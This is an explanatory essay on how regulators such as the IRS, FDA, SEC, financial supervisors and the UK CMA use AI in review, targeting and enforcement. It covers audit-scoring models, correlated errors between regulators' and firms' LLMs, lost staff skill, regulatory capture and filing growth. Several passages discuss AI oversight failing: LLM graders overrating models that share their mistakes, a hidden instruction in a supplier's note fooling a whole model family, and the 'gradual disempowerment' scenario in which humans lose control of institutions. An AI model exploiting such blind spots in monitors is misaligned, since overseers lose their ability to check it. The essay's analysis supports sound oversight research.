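# Regulators' use of AI in their own review, inspection and enforcement work

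## How regulators work and where AI enters

A regulator is a public body that reviews or inspects others, or enforces rules against them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the American securities markets. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes and audits taxpayers, so it is also a regulator in this sense. The companies, taxpayers, claimants and applicants that regulators deal with are the regulated parties.

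Officials at regulators used to make every judgement themselves by reading files. Computers have taken over parts of that work since the 1960s, and AI systems that read and write text have recently taken over more. This is called delegation, which means letting a system do part of a judgement that an official used to make, whether that part is summarising a file or issuing the decision.

Government use of AI is already common. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) found that 45% of the 142 most significant US federal departments and agencies had experimented with AI or machine learning, and it listed 157 uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) reports that two years later, a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found over 1,200 uses, including some that agencies had only planned.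 Karanicolas suspects that both counts are incomplete. They are also a poor measure of how much agencies delegate to AI, since a chatbot that answers housing questions and a model that picks companies for investigation each count as one use.

### The four jobs

Most people associate the FDA with reviewing applications. A company that wants to sell a new drug sends in its trial results, and reviewers judge whether the drug is safe and works. Patent offices do the same kind of work with inventions, and benefit agencies do it with claims. Agencies use AI in this work mainly to read long documents. Turow (2026), in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, written for the law firm Skadden, relays FDA leaders' accounts of AI in application review, inspection planning and responses to records requests.

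Regulators that cannot examine everyone have to choose. In fiscal year 1986, the IRS received about 102.2 million individual tax returns and audited about 1.1 million, or roughly one in a hundred. Targeting means using a score or model to choose whom or what to examine. The federal Food Safety and Inspection Service, for instance, uses predictions to help decide which sites to test.

Regulators also inspect and enforce. An inspector from the Environmental Protection Agency might walk through a factory and find hazardous waste in leaking drums, and the agency could then order a clean-up or seek a fine. In financial markets the evidence is data, and the SEC has a tool called ATLAS to help find insider trading. It compares the behaviour of traders who made money with that of traders who lost it.

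Regulators also write rules. An agency that wants to limit a pollutant publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. Some agencies use software to process those comments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also analyses consumers' complaints, which can help it find where a rule is missing.

### Fixed rules, scores and language models

People use "AI" for machines that work and fail in quite different ways. Karanicolas deliberately defines it broadly because he worries about software that replaces an official's judgement, and fairly simple software can do that.

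The simplest kind is a fixed rule. A programmer writes down a condition, and a computer applies it to every file. The IRS annual report for 1970 describes a program that checked the arithmetic and tax rates on 88.4 million returns and found an error in about one in twelve. It caught both underpayments and overpayments, including $212.3 million that 2.8 million taxpayers would otherwise have overpaid. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so if it misstates the law or its author overlooked a situation, it goes wrong in every matching case. This happened when Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts from averaged income.

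Rules of this kind were also a clumsy way to choose targets. Hiniker describes the IRS's experience from inside the agency in *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*. In 1960, staff picked returns by hand, did not get through them all, and did not apply uniform standards to the ones they reached. The IRS then programmed the staff's criteria into computers, which flagged far more returns than anyone could audit, so people went back to sorting by hand. Next, the agency ranked returns by the number of criteria each met. That worked much better, but it wrongly treated the criteria as independent and equally important.

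A statistical model replaces such hand-set criteria with weights that its builders calculate from past cases. The IRS's version, in full use from 1971, is the discriminant function, or DIF. To build it, the agency audited a random sample of taxpayers in depth and picked out two groups: returns where the audit raised the tax a lot, and returns where it changed little or nothing. It then compared the groups line by line. In Hiniker's made-up example, 20% of the high-change returns report between $201 and $225 on some line of the form, and only 8% of the others do. The ratio is 20/8 = 2.5, so an amount in that range points towards an audit. Amounts above $450 turn up in 1% of the high-change group and 5% of the others, a ratio of 0.2, and point away from one. The formula multiplies each ratio $r_i$ by a weight $\lambda_i$, which allows for lines that tend to move together, and adds up the results:

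$$\text{score} = \lambda_1 r_1 + \lambda_2 r_2 + \dots + \lambda_n r_n$$

With a weight of 2, the amount in the low range adds 5 points to a return's score and the amount above $450 adds 0.4. Most lines of the form contributed almost nothing, and the developers generally dropped lines until ten to fifteen were left.

The IRS tested this on 13,000 returns that nobody had reviewed. It used each method to select 10% of them, as if that were all it could audit, then audited every return selected by any method. The score was best at finding returns with a large change in tax. Hiniker doesn't say by how much, and the agency was evaluating its own work, but auditing every return selected by any method is a fair way to compare them.

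A high score means only that similar returns often turn out to be wrong. Some high scorers will have done nothing wrong, some cheats will score low, and tuning can't eliminate both kinds of error. Karanicolas also points out that such models learn from old enforcement data, which may be a bad guide to new kinds of misconduct, that their accuracy can drift over time, and that they handle borderline cases badly.

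The formula also includes its developers' choices. One was a policy choice about what counts as a successful audit, and for some years it was part of a statistical method that few outsiders could have read. Hiniker recounts that the DIF developers left out returns where an audit had lowered the tax, because those returns had no common profile, and he maintains that this did not harm people who were owed money. But Lowe (1976), in *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, testimony to Congress on behalf of the GAO, said that people who had overpaid were less likely to be audited, partly because of a bias in the formulas but mostly because staff could not identify an overpayer from the return alone. The IRS later redefined its groups to count tax changes in either direction, which Hiniker attributes to politics and expects to reduce efficiency somewhat.

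Developers train a large language model (LLM) on enormous amounts of text until it can continue a passage plausibly. An official uses it by typing a question or giving it a document. Nobody has to write a rule for the task or audit a sample first, so the same tool can summarise a clinical trial and draft a letter. Its typical error is the hallucination, a fluent but false statement, such as a reference to a study that does not exist. Officials know that a risk score is rough, but a hallucinated sentence looks exactly like a true one. They can detect it only by checking the source, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Omissions are probably worse, because a summary that leaves out an unfavourable result gives the reader nothing to check.

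An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task of several steps with tools. The FDA announced agents for all its employees on 1 December 2025, according to Jones Day's *Trump Administration Updates for the Life Sciences Industry Q1 2026* (2026). The FDA describes them as systems that work by "planning, reasoning, and executing multi-step actions", with built-in guidelines that include human oversight. Employees choose whether to use them. Errors can accumulate over an agent's steps. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole chain has only about a 77% chance of being right. If an agent misreads a table early on, its later steps rely on that misreading, and an official who checks only the final memo may miss the error because the memo is internally consistent.

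### How much judgement moves

An agency's choice of technology does not determine how much it delegates. Delegation ranges roughly from search and summary, through ranking and recommendation, to automated decisions.

The use of Elsa, the FDA's LLM assistant, falls at the search-and-summary end of the range of regulatory AI uses when a reviewer asks it to summarize a file and then judges the application herself.

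The DIF score is an example of ranking. In the 1970s, according to Lowe, an IRS district office would order, say, 500 returns from middle-income people without a business, and receive the 500 with the highest scores in its area. Experienced staff called classifiers then removed returns from the batch that did not need an audit, for instance because an attached document explained a large deduction.

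A recommendation goes further than a ranking because the system proposes something about a particular case, which an official then accepts or rejects. The Social Security Administration's tool for correcting errors in how it adjudicates benefit claims roughly fits this category. Rankings and recommendations are both decision support, which means an official should weigh them before deciding.

An automated decision reaches a person or company without any official having judged the individual case, and it does not require advanced technology. Early IRS computers sent out form letters demanding corrections, and Accounting Today's *The IRS really needs a new computer system* says these letters did what field audits had done before. Karanicolas gives a harsher example from Arkansas, Idaho and other states, where automated allocation of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes,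 led to drastic cuts in services for housebound patients. Their complaints had no effect until legal aid and civil liberties lawyers sued.

A low rate of complaints is weak evidence that a system works, because people often don't object when such a letter is wrong. Lowe's team looked at cases in which the IRS had corrected, by post, deductions that seemed unallowable. It found mistaken adjustments in about 6% of cases at the two centres it visited. Staff had made these mistakes, not a computer. Most of the taxpayers in the sample whom the IRS had overcharged agreed to pay, and Lowe partly blamed the form letter, which gave the impression that they could do little about it.

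The scale also simplifies what happens in practice. Ranking counts as decision support because a person looks at the top of the list, but nobody looks at the bottom. The IRS's DIF system did not select returns that scored below a national cutoff. Although the score was only advice about the 500 taxpayers above the cutoff, it in effect ruled out an audit for everyone below it unless the agency had some other reason to pull their return.

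The person who reviews the top of the list may not add much. In 1976, Lowe judged DIF to be effective but said no one knew how far the classifiers changed the result. Past evaluations had concentrated on the computer and virtually ignored them. The GAO recommended that the IRS measure their influence, but the IRS showed no strong willingness to do so. The question is still a good one for any agency that points to its human review, an official's check of an AI output before it takes effect. The concern is now called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows that it is wrong. Engstrom and colleagues propose detecting it by having officials decide a random sample of cases without the tool, then comparing the results. This is sensible, but the agency has to keep people who can still decide such cases unaided.

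### Why regulators adopt it

Regulators use AI mostly because they have more files than staff to read them. An agency that loses staff, or gets more filings for the same staff, must either read less of each file or have a machine read it. Regulators used fixed rules and scoring models for decades before LLMs existed. The IRS was auditing only 1–2% of returns in the 1980s and built models in response. It was still using them decades later, when TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the agency, examined how it used DIF scores to select returns in fiscal years 2014 to 2016.

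The amount of data has also grown. Karanicolas cites the New York Stock Exchange, where daily trading now runs into the billions, and medical devices that use AI, whose performance can degrade after the FDA approves them. He argues that monitoring these devices in use takes so much data that the regulator needs AI tools of its own, which would mean that regulators have to adopt AI because the companies they oversee have adopted it.

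Agencies also use AI because political leaders tell them to. Akin Gump's *FDA and HHS Appoint AI Chiefs* connects the appointment of the FDA's first chief AI officer with a January 2025 executive order and a White House budget office memorandum on accelerating federal use of AI. Hogan Lovells' *FDA says Agentic AI is used for premarket reviews, inspections, and more* places the FDA's tools within an AI strategy for its whole parent department. Under orders like these, an agency has little choice about whether to use AI, though it can still choose where.

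An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full.

The FDA's (2026) web page on super intelligence accordingly covers both the agency's oversight of the technology, which companies are adopting in nearly every kind of product it regulates, and the agency's use of it in its own work. USC Schaeffer Center's *Invest in FDA's Use and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) combines the two in a single recommendation, which seems to assume that more of one goes with more of the other. Using AI every day may teach a regulator's staff where it fails. But a regulator that delegates part of its own judgement to AI to get through its files may also find it awkward to tell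 a drug company or a bank that the company or bank relies on AI too much.

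## Why using AI might weaken a regulator's power to limit it

Suppose a bank regulator wants to forbid banks from refusing a loan unless an employee has read the application. It must be able to tell when the banks' models get applications wrong, have no reason of its own to ignore those errors, and be able to make the banks comply. A regulator that delegates its own work to AI might gradually stop meeting these conditions. This could happen even if AI improves the regulator's decisions, for example by helping it choose better audit targets.

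### What independence consists of

Independence here has three parts. The first is that the regulator has enough knowledge of its own not to rely on the firm that sells or uses an AI system to find out whether it works. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack this knowledge turn to experts, who in AI mostly work for dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer.

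The second part is having no stake in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, says auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, and it does not count a company's internal audit department as independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. An agency that has promised its minister large savings from AI has one of these harder conflicts, which disclosure forms do not cover.

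The third part is the power to act, which means legal authority, enough staff and a practical ability to say no. American agencies have recently lost some of this power for reasons unrelated to their own use of AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a ninety-year arrangement under which Congress could protect the leaders of expert agencies from being removed by the president. Federal agencies meanwhile reported 3,611 uses of AI and labelled 445 of them high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. If one of these agencies declines to limit companies' use of AI, the reason may be pressure from the president rather than the agency's own use of AI.

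A regulator can be independent of a firm in some ways but not others. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator scores 3 for control, but if that auditor runs the firm's own AI model and reads the firm's self-reported logs, the audit scores 0 overall. This rule is blunt, and Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a 2 on one scale need not equal a 2 on another. Still, it seems right that a legal mandate can't make up for a check that fails whenever the firm's own check fails.

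### Regulatory capture and gradual disempowerment

People suspected regulators of serving the firms they oversee long before AI. In 1971 the economist George Stigler wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Scholars call this regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An essay on the economics site ProMarket criticizes Stigler for overclaiming, starting with the words "as a rule".

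In the classic theory, regulatory capture works through interests, because a few firms with a lot to gain organise better than a public whose members each lose a little. Later writers added cognitive capture, in which officials absorb an industry's way of thinking without getting anything for it. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, capture is more likely when innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and there is an information gap between industry and regulator, and all three conditions are present in AI.

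Delegating work to AI could produce a similar result without any lobbying or persuasion. A bank and its regulator might buy the same product for the same sensible reasons, and the regulator's staff would then get much the same assessment of a loan file as the bank's staff do.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about whole societies. In their account, states and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and markets can't run without human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can object or refuse. If AI replaces these people, the government no longer depends on them. Oversight boards could remain in place and still struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy, and any review of those systems "may depend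 on yet more AI-driven cognition". Competition and the search for efficiency are enough to cause this without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by following a rule, the stronger their incentive to get around it. They think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

This argument is supported by analogies rather than measurements. One analogy is with oil states, which depend little on their citizens' taxes and are less accountable to them. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a serious problem for a forecast about civilisation but a smaller one for a claim about regulators, because existing models could be enough for an agency to lose control over the banks it regulates. Proof that this had happened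 would be very weak evidence about the risk of human extinction.

For a single agency, the worry consists of four modest claims, any of which could be true without the others. The agency's AI may miss the same faults as the firms' AI. Its staff may lose the skill to judge without the tool. A strict limit on others' use of AI might imply that the agency's own use is wrong. And filings might grow until only machines can read them, so that the agency can no longer stop using AI.

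### Shared errors

Suppose a company checks its own filing with an AI system that misses 10% of the faults, and the regulator then checks the filing with a system that also misses 10%. Out of 1,000 faults, the company misses 100. If the regulator's misses are independent of the company's, the regulator catches 90 of those 100, and 10 faults, or 1% of the total, get past both. If both systems miss the same faults, the regulator catches none of the 100, and 10% of the total get past both.

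Real systems fall somewhere between. Write $p$ for the share of faults that each check misses and $\rho$ for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. Then

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

and with $p = 0.10$ this is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine LLMs from seven developers. The models read pairs of short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Kohli calculates that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent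 ones.

With 0.39 in the formula, about 4.5% of faults would get past both the company and the regulator. The regulator would catch 55 of the 100 faults the company missed, instead of 90.

An agency can reduce the errors it shares with its firms by buying a different model from theirs, but many would remain. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used panels of LLMs to check product data for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. In the worked example, that difference would reduce joint misses from 5.8% to 4.1%, compared with 1% if the errors were independent.

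Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. This is a different quantity from $\rho$, so it can't be used in the formula. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that models will still share errors as they improve, although they will make fewer of them.

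Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. A regulator that tests firms' AI with similar AI will therefore tend to find that it works well, and so will see less reason to restrict it.

None of these tests involved a drug application or a bank's accounts, so applying their results to regulators is a guess. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a similar guess about auditors, using values they chose rather than measured. When the auditor uses the same model family and tools as the audited system, the estimated joint miss rate is about 9%. It falls to 4.9% with another vendor's model, and to 1.4% with added checks that use no AI, such as a program that matches invoices to orders. The 1.4% estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the overall set-up also does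 well on faults the matching program wasn't written to find. If it doesn't, the joint miss rate for those faults stays at about 4.9%.

Adding more copies of the same model won't help catch an error they all make. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's note works on every model in a family, a panel of ten models from that family will miss it.

A fairly poor human reader can do as well as a good model at catching what another model missed. In the example with a correlation of 0.39, the regulator's AI misses 45 of the 100 faults that the company missed. A human reader who misses 45% of all faults, for reasons unrelated to the company's AI, would do just as well. In practice, the human's misses would be somewhat related to the AI's, because hard files are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together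 far more often than chance would predict.

An agency could test for shared errors by planting known faults in sample filings, running both its own system and the firm's on them, and counting the faults that both miss. If the agency's system caught nearly 90% of what the firm's system missed, there would be little to worry about at these error rates. If it caught only half, the agency would have lost a good part of its independent knowledge. Surveys can count the cases where a regulator and a firm share a supplier, but a shared supplier shows only that their errors could coincide.

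### Lost skill

Officials who stop reading files may lose the ability to tell when an AI tool has misread one. Experienced staff can get out of practice, and new staff may never learn. The second problem takes longer to show and is harder to reverse, because by then the people who could have taught the new staff have retired.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how human skill can decline before AI is able to do the job. In what they call "anticipatory disinvestment", firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in the human skill, and the resulting lack of skill makes the takeover more necessary. They are writing about the labour market, but the description would also fit an agency that hires fewer toxicologists because it expects AI to read the toxicology reports, which would look like an ordinary budget decision on paper.

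The counterargument is that regulators learn about AI by using it. Cenfri's *Regulating with AI* (2026), addressed to African financial regulators, recommends starting with low-risk uses such as summarising documents to build "AI fluency", and warns that a regulator that holds back will lack the skills to oversee a changing sector. It offers no measurements, but the point is plausible, because someone who has seen an LLM invent a reference will probably ask a bank better questions about its LLM.

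Both sides may be right, because they mean different skills. Limiting a bank's use of AI requires knowing both how LLMs fail and what a bad loan book looks like. Using an LLM teaches only the first, and only through errors that someone catches. An examiner who has never read a full loan file won't notice that the summary left out the worst loan, and so will learn nothing from the omission.

The random sample of unaided cases that Engstrom and colleagues propose would also help test this claim if an agency repeated it over the years. Short experiments can show whether people defer to a tool, but they can hardly show how ten years of using it affects an examiner. Falling accuracy on the unaided cases would support the claim only if a comparable office without the tool did not show the same fall, since accuracy also drops when experienced people leave. Steady accuracy would count against the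 claim, as would evidence that officials who use AI find more faults in companies' AI systems than officials who don't.

### A limit that would condemn the regulator's own practice

A tax authority might want to stop accountants from filing AI-drafted returns unless a person has checked every figure, while its own staff send out AI-drafted letters after a quick glance. The accountants' lawyers would certainly bring this up. The authority could then drop the rule, check its own letters more carefully or defend the double standard, and only dropping the rule would weaken its power over others.

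The double standard may be defensible, because a company gains from a filing that is wrong in its favour, while an official usually gains nothing from a mistake. But a tax authority can take people's money, which is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard than an accountant.

Of the four claims, this one seems the least certain in theory, because an agency that wants to avoid the embarrassment of looking inconsistent could tighten its own use of AI just as easily as relax its rules for others. Cenfri expects regulators to put their own AI under proper governance, as they tell firms to do. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same grading scheme to AI being audited and AI doing the auditing, so a model that audits invoices drafted by its own model family gets a 0 for shared technology. An agency that publicly held itself and the firms it regulates to a single standard of this kind would find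 it hard to excuse itself quietly.

A common response is to separate the people who write the rules from the people who use the tools. Governments have tried something similar with AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that leaving regulation to other agencies makes it easier for the institutes to work with industry, but that combining technical expertise and regulatory power in a single agency could also have benefits. The same trade-off would apply inside a tax authority. Rule-writers who never use the tools have less reason to defend them, but they also don't learn from using AI, which was supposed to be the benefit. Separation may also offer little protection if both units report to the director who bought the tools.

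Evidence on this claim is hard to interpret, because an agency that adopts AI and then writes a permissive rule may be protecting its own habits or may have learned that the practice is safe. Researchers who study regulatory capture have the same difficulty. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, thinks capture is clear when an agency abjectly fails to protect the public and the firms it regulates had considerable influence over it, as with the BP oil spill of 2010. It is less clear when an agency has merely adopted a policy that the firms like.

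The best evidence would be a document showing that officials weakened a draft rule because their own AI tools would have broken it. Without such a document, it would be fairly strong support if agencies that adopted AI early wrote weaker limits than similar agencies that adopted it late, and if the gap was widest for the exact uses the early adopters had taken up. An agency that restricted firms' use of a practice it was using itself, or gave up the practice in order to restrict it, would be a counterexample.

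### Filings that only machines can read

Regulators were receiving overlong filings before LLMs existed. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argues that participants in American rule-making have an incentive to send too much information rather than too little, because neither Congress nor the courts make anyone filter it. In a shorter version, Wagner (2011) writes that the system encourages participants to overwhelm agencies with complex material, and that the decisions become obscure to all but the best-informed insiders.

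In a recent example from Caputo, changing a single number in the American air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. At five minutes each, reading the comments would take about 58,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly thirty people, though any duplicates would reduce that.

LLMs could create a loop in which longer filings lead an agency to use LLMs, and that use leads to still longer filings. LLMs make long filings easier to write, so filings grow and the agency uses an LLM to get through them. Filers used to risk having part of a long filing go unread, but an LLM can process every page, so filings grow again. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 filings of 100 pages a year and has 20 people who can each read 5,000 pages, just enough to read everything. If the filings grow to 300 pages and half of the readers leave, the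 remaining ten can read only one page in six. The agency then can't stop using the LLM. It also can't easily require others to have a person read every page they produce, because it couldn't meet that requirement itself.

The simplest defence is a page limit. If the trouble comes from a failure to filter, as Wagner thinks, lawmakers or agencies can impose a filter, and an agency that returns overlong filings doesn't need AI to read them. Page limits are a problem when safety data is necessarily long, as it sometimes is, but they show that the loop isn't inevitable.

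A broader reply to all four claims is that independence may not have to come from the agency. A court, an auditor, a legislature or the press could catch what the agency misses. Caputo thinks AI could help courts and Congress question large records at low cost. He also proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would reward agencies for auditing their AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Judges would check that the audits had taken place instead of trusting the agency's expertise.

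Kulveit and colleagues call their general objection to such fixes "shifted burdens". If one institution has to correct another, the fix depends on the correcting institution, which faces the same pressures to use AI. A court that uses a third similar model to help read an AI-written filing and an AI-written review could miss the same fault that the first two models missed. Unlike a regulator, though, a court handles one dispute at a time, so a judge and two lawyers can still read a single file properly. But somebody has to bring the case, and this usually happens after the harm.

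Growth in the length of filings should be easy to observe. If AI-written filings are making an agency dependent on AI review, pages per filing should rise faster once filers adopt LLMs, the number of human readers should fall, and an office that switches its tool off for a month should miss its deadlines. If lengths stay flat, page limits hold or the office copes, the agency can still stop using AI. Evidence about outside checks is more ambiguous. When a court overturns a decision that an agency's AI-assisted review had passed, the ruling shows that the court is independent, but also that the agency needed the court to catch the error.

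## Financial and market supervisors in surveys and in practice

The worries about shared errors, lost skill and dependence assume that regulators have delegated much of their work to AI. Financial regulators, often called supervisors, described their own use of AI in two recent surveys, and most of them had not delegated that much.

### How regulators grade themselves

The broader survey appears in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, 628 organisations filled in its questionnaires. They were 203 fintechs (digital-first financial firms), 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers, 146 companies that sell AI to the sector, and 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Each firm and regulator graded how far it had adopted AI:

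| Grade | Firms (352) | Regulators (130) |
|---|---|---|
| Very limited or none | 3% | 8% |
| Exploring | 16% | 40% |
| Piloting | 41% | 33% |
| Scaling | 26% | 18% |
| Transforming | 14% | 2% |

The Cambridge Centre classes the top two grades as advanced adoption, which covers 40% of firms and 19% of regulators (25 of the 130). The published figure for regulators is 20% because it adds rounded shares. Regulators trailed firms in both high-income countries, where 51% of firms and 33% of regulators were advanced, and the rest of the world, where the shares were 32% and 10%.

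The grades are vague, though. A regulator could call itself "scaling" because every employee has a chatbot, or because a model picks the banks it inspects. The report's chapter on use inside regulators is more informative because it covers 28 separate tasks. The most common use was market surveillance, the search for misconduct in trading. Of the 74 regulators that do this task, 23 (31%) had a tool in pilot or in full use, and only 7 of those had fully deployed one. The share was 27% for checks on money laundering and 25% for financial conduct and consumer protection, and most of those tools were also pilots.

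Far fewer regulators were using or piloting AI for work close to a formal decision, such as screening licence applications (about 14%). The Cambridge Centre suggests this is because licensing criteria are largely qualitative, such as whether a bank's governance is sound, which makes it hard to define the right answers for a model to learn from. Rejected applicants will also want reasons, and a complex model may not provide any that an official can defend. So regulators have mostly started with targeting and left licensing to people. A count of tools doesn't measure how closely officials check their output.

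The low numbers seem to reflect practical obstacles rather than a deliberate limit on delegation. Regulators said they were held back by a lack of training (48%), a lack of talent (47%) and poor data (46%). Most (78%) expected AI to have a significant or transformative effect on their objectives by 2030. The World Economic Forum's *How better data practices are shaping the next phase of financial supervision* (2026) cites the other survey, in which 38% called weak data governance a material barrier. Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues analysed 112 financial authorities in 97 countries and found that those with institution-wide digital strategies used about 20 more supervisory applications on average. This doesn't prove that strategies cause adoption, since an authority may write one because it already likes the technology, but it suggests that many regulators will delegate more once they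 are organised to do it.

### What regulators know about firms' AI

Only 24% of the regulators in the Cambridge survey collected data on how far firms had adopted AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Even fewer collected data on harder questions, such as whether AI was making markets move together, which only 5% tracked.

These figures allow a rough test of the claim that regulators learn about AI by using it. In the same survey, 67 regulators were at least piloting generative AI and 28 collected data on firms' adoption. Even if all 28 were among the 67, 39 regulators were trying generative AI without reporting that they collected such data. Their staff may still have learned from the experience, but using AI evidently doesn't lead a regulator directly to ask how its firms use it. A better test would compare how often users and non-users of AI collect data on firms' adoption,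 preferably before and after the users adopted it themselves.

Regulators also viewed their own use of AI more favourably than firms' use. On consumer protection, 27% thought firms' use supported their objectives and 27% thought it made them harder to achieve. For regulators' own use, the figures were 60% and 5%. This difference may be reasonable, since regulators don't sell financial products to consumers. However, 63% said it was difficult to measure the value of the AI they had deployed, so their optimism can't be based on much measurement.

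Regulators also worried less than firms about losing skills. The Cambridge Centre asked about the loss of human oversight together with "collective forgetting", when an organisation can no longer do a task by hand. About 60% of traditional financial institutions counted this among the leading risks, compared with 42% of regulators. Fewer regulators have adopted AI widely, so they may have had less chance to notice the problem.

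### The same suppliers

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as an LLM, that other organisations adapt to their own tasks. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of regulators and 63% of firms used third-party foundation models for internal work. OpenAI was the most common supplier for both groups, used by 48% of regulators and 76% of firms. If the two groups' choices were unrelated, a regulator and a firm picked at random would both use OpenAI about 36% of the time (0.48 × 0.76).

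So a bank and its regulator could easily make the same mistake for the same reason, but the survey doesn't show that they do. "OpenAI" covers many models of different ages, and respondents could name several suppliers. A regulator might use an OpenAI model to draft emails but run its market surveillance on a statistical model built by its own staff. And 24% of regulators used no foundation model, compared with 5% of firms, so those regulators don't yet have an LLM that could misread a file in the same way as a firm's.

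A regulator that avoids OpenAI is still at risk, because LLMs from different companies share many of the same errors. To estimate this risk, a regulator would first need to know which models its firms use and for what, but only 18% of regulators collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers.

### A second survey with lower numbers

The other survey covers 148 supervisors. The Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions published it in December 2025, and Fernández, Charnay and colleagues report its results in an article for S&P Global, the credit-rating and data company. Of the supervisors, 36% said generative AI was not yet applicable to their work, 30% were at an early exploratory stage, 16% had pilots, 16% had limited deployment and 2% had sustained deployment with continuous improvement.

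That puts 34% at the pilot stage or beyond, while the Cambridge Centre's figure for generative AI is 52%. The Cambridge Centre collected some of its answers later, which may explain a little of the difference, but the questions may explain more. A supervisor whose staff use a chatbot for emails might tick "not yet applicable" in a survey about supervisory technology, but count it as a pilot in a survey about AI in general. An 18-point gap between two surveys of similar size is a good reason not to rely on either figure. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) cites the December survey's finding that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use supervisory technology, a wider category that includes tools without any AI.

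Fernández and colleagues compare the 2% of supervisors that reported "sustained deployment with continuous improvement" with 30% of financial institutions that claimed to have fully deployed generative AI. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the supervisors' category sounds stricter. There is still likely a gap, since the Cambridge survey, which measured firms and regulators on the same scale, also found regulators well behind.

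Neither survey can show how well the tools work, because both rely on self-reporting. The Cambridge Centre recruited through partner networks and LinkedIn, and it warns that organisations more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. If so, the true share of advanced regulators is below 19%. Its survey also included only two regulators from North America, and its list of participants includes the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England but no identifiably American body.

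In the December survey, 54% of supervisors said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models. An agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to say this, but such an admission is still easier to believe than a claim of progress because it is awkward for a supervisor to put in writing.

### An agent that goes through the checkout

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in the UK. One practice it looks for is drip pricing, in which a website shows a low price first and adds mandatory fees during checkout. Checking for this by hand means clicking through one purchase after another. The CMA developed an AI agent to go through purchases at scale and capture what a customer would see, according to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2026), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work.

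DRCF doesn't set out the agent's inner steps, but most of them follow from the task. The agent has to open a product page and record the first price. It then has to put the product in the basket, turn down optional extras, fill in the forms and save each page until the final price appears. Finally, it has to compare the two prices and identify which added charges were compulsory. Suppose a hotel advertises a room at £80, adds a compulsory £15 cleaning fee and offers breakfast for £10. The hidden charge is £15. An agent that accepts breakfast by mistake would report £25, and one that mistakes the cleaning fee for an optional extra would report no hidden charge.

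An official can check a reported case by looking at the saved pages, without trusting the agent. Cases the agent misses are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to look at them. The CMA could estimate how many there are by having staff make the same purchases on a random sample of the websites the agent cleared.

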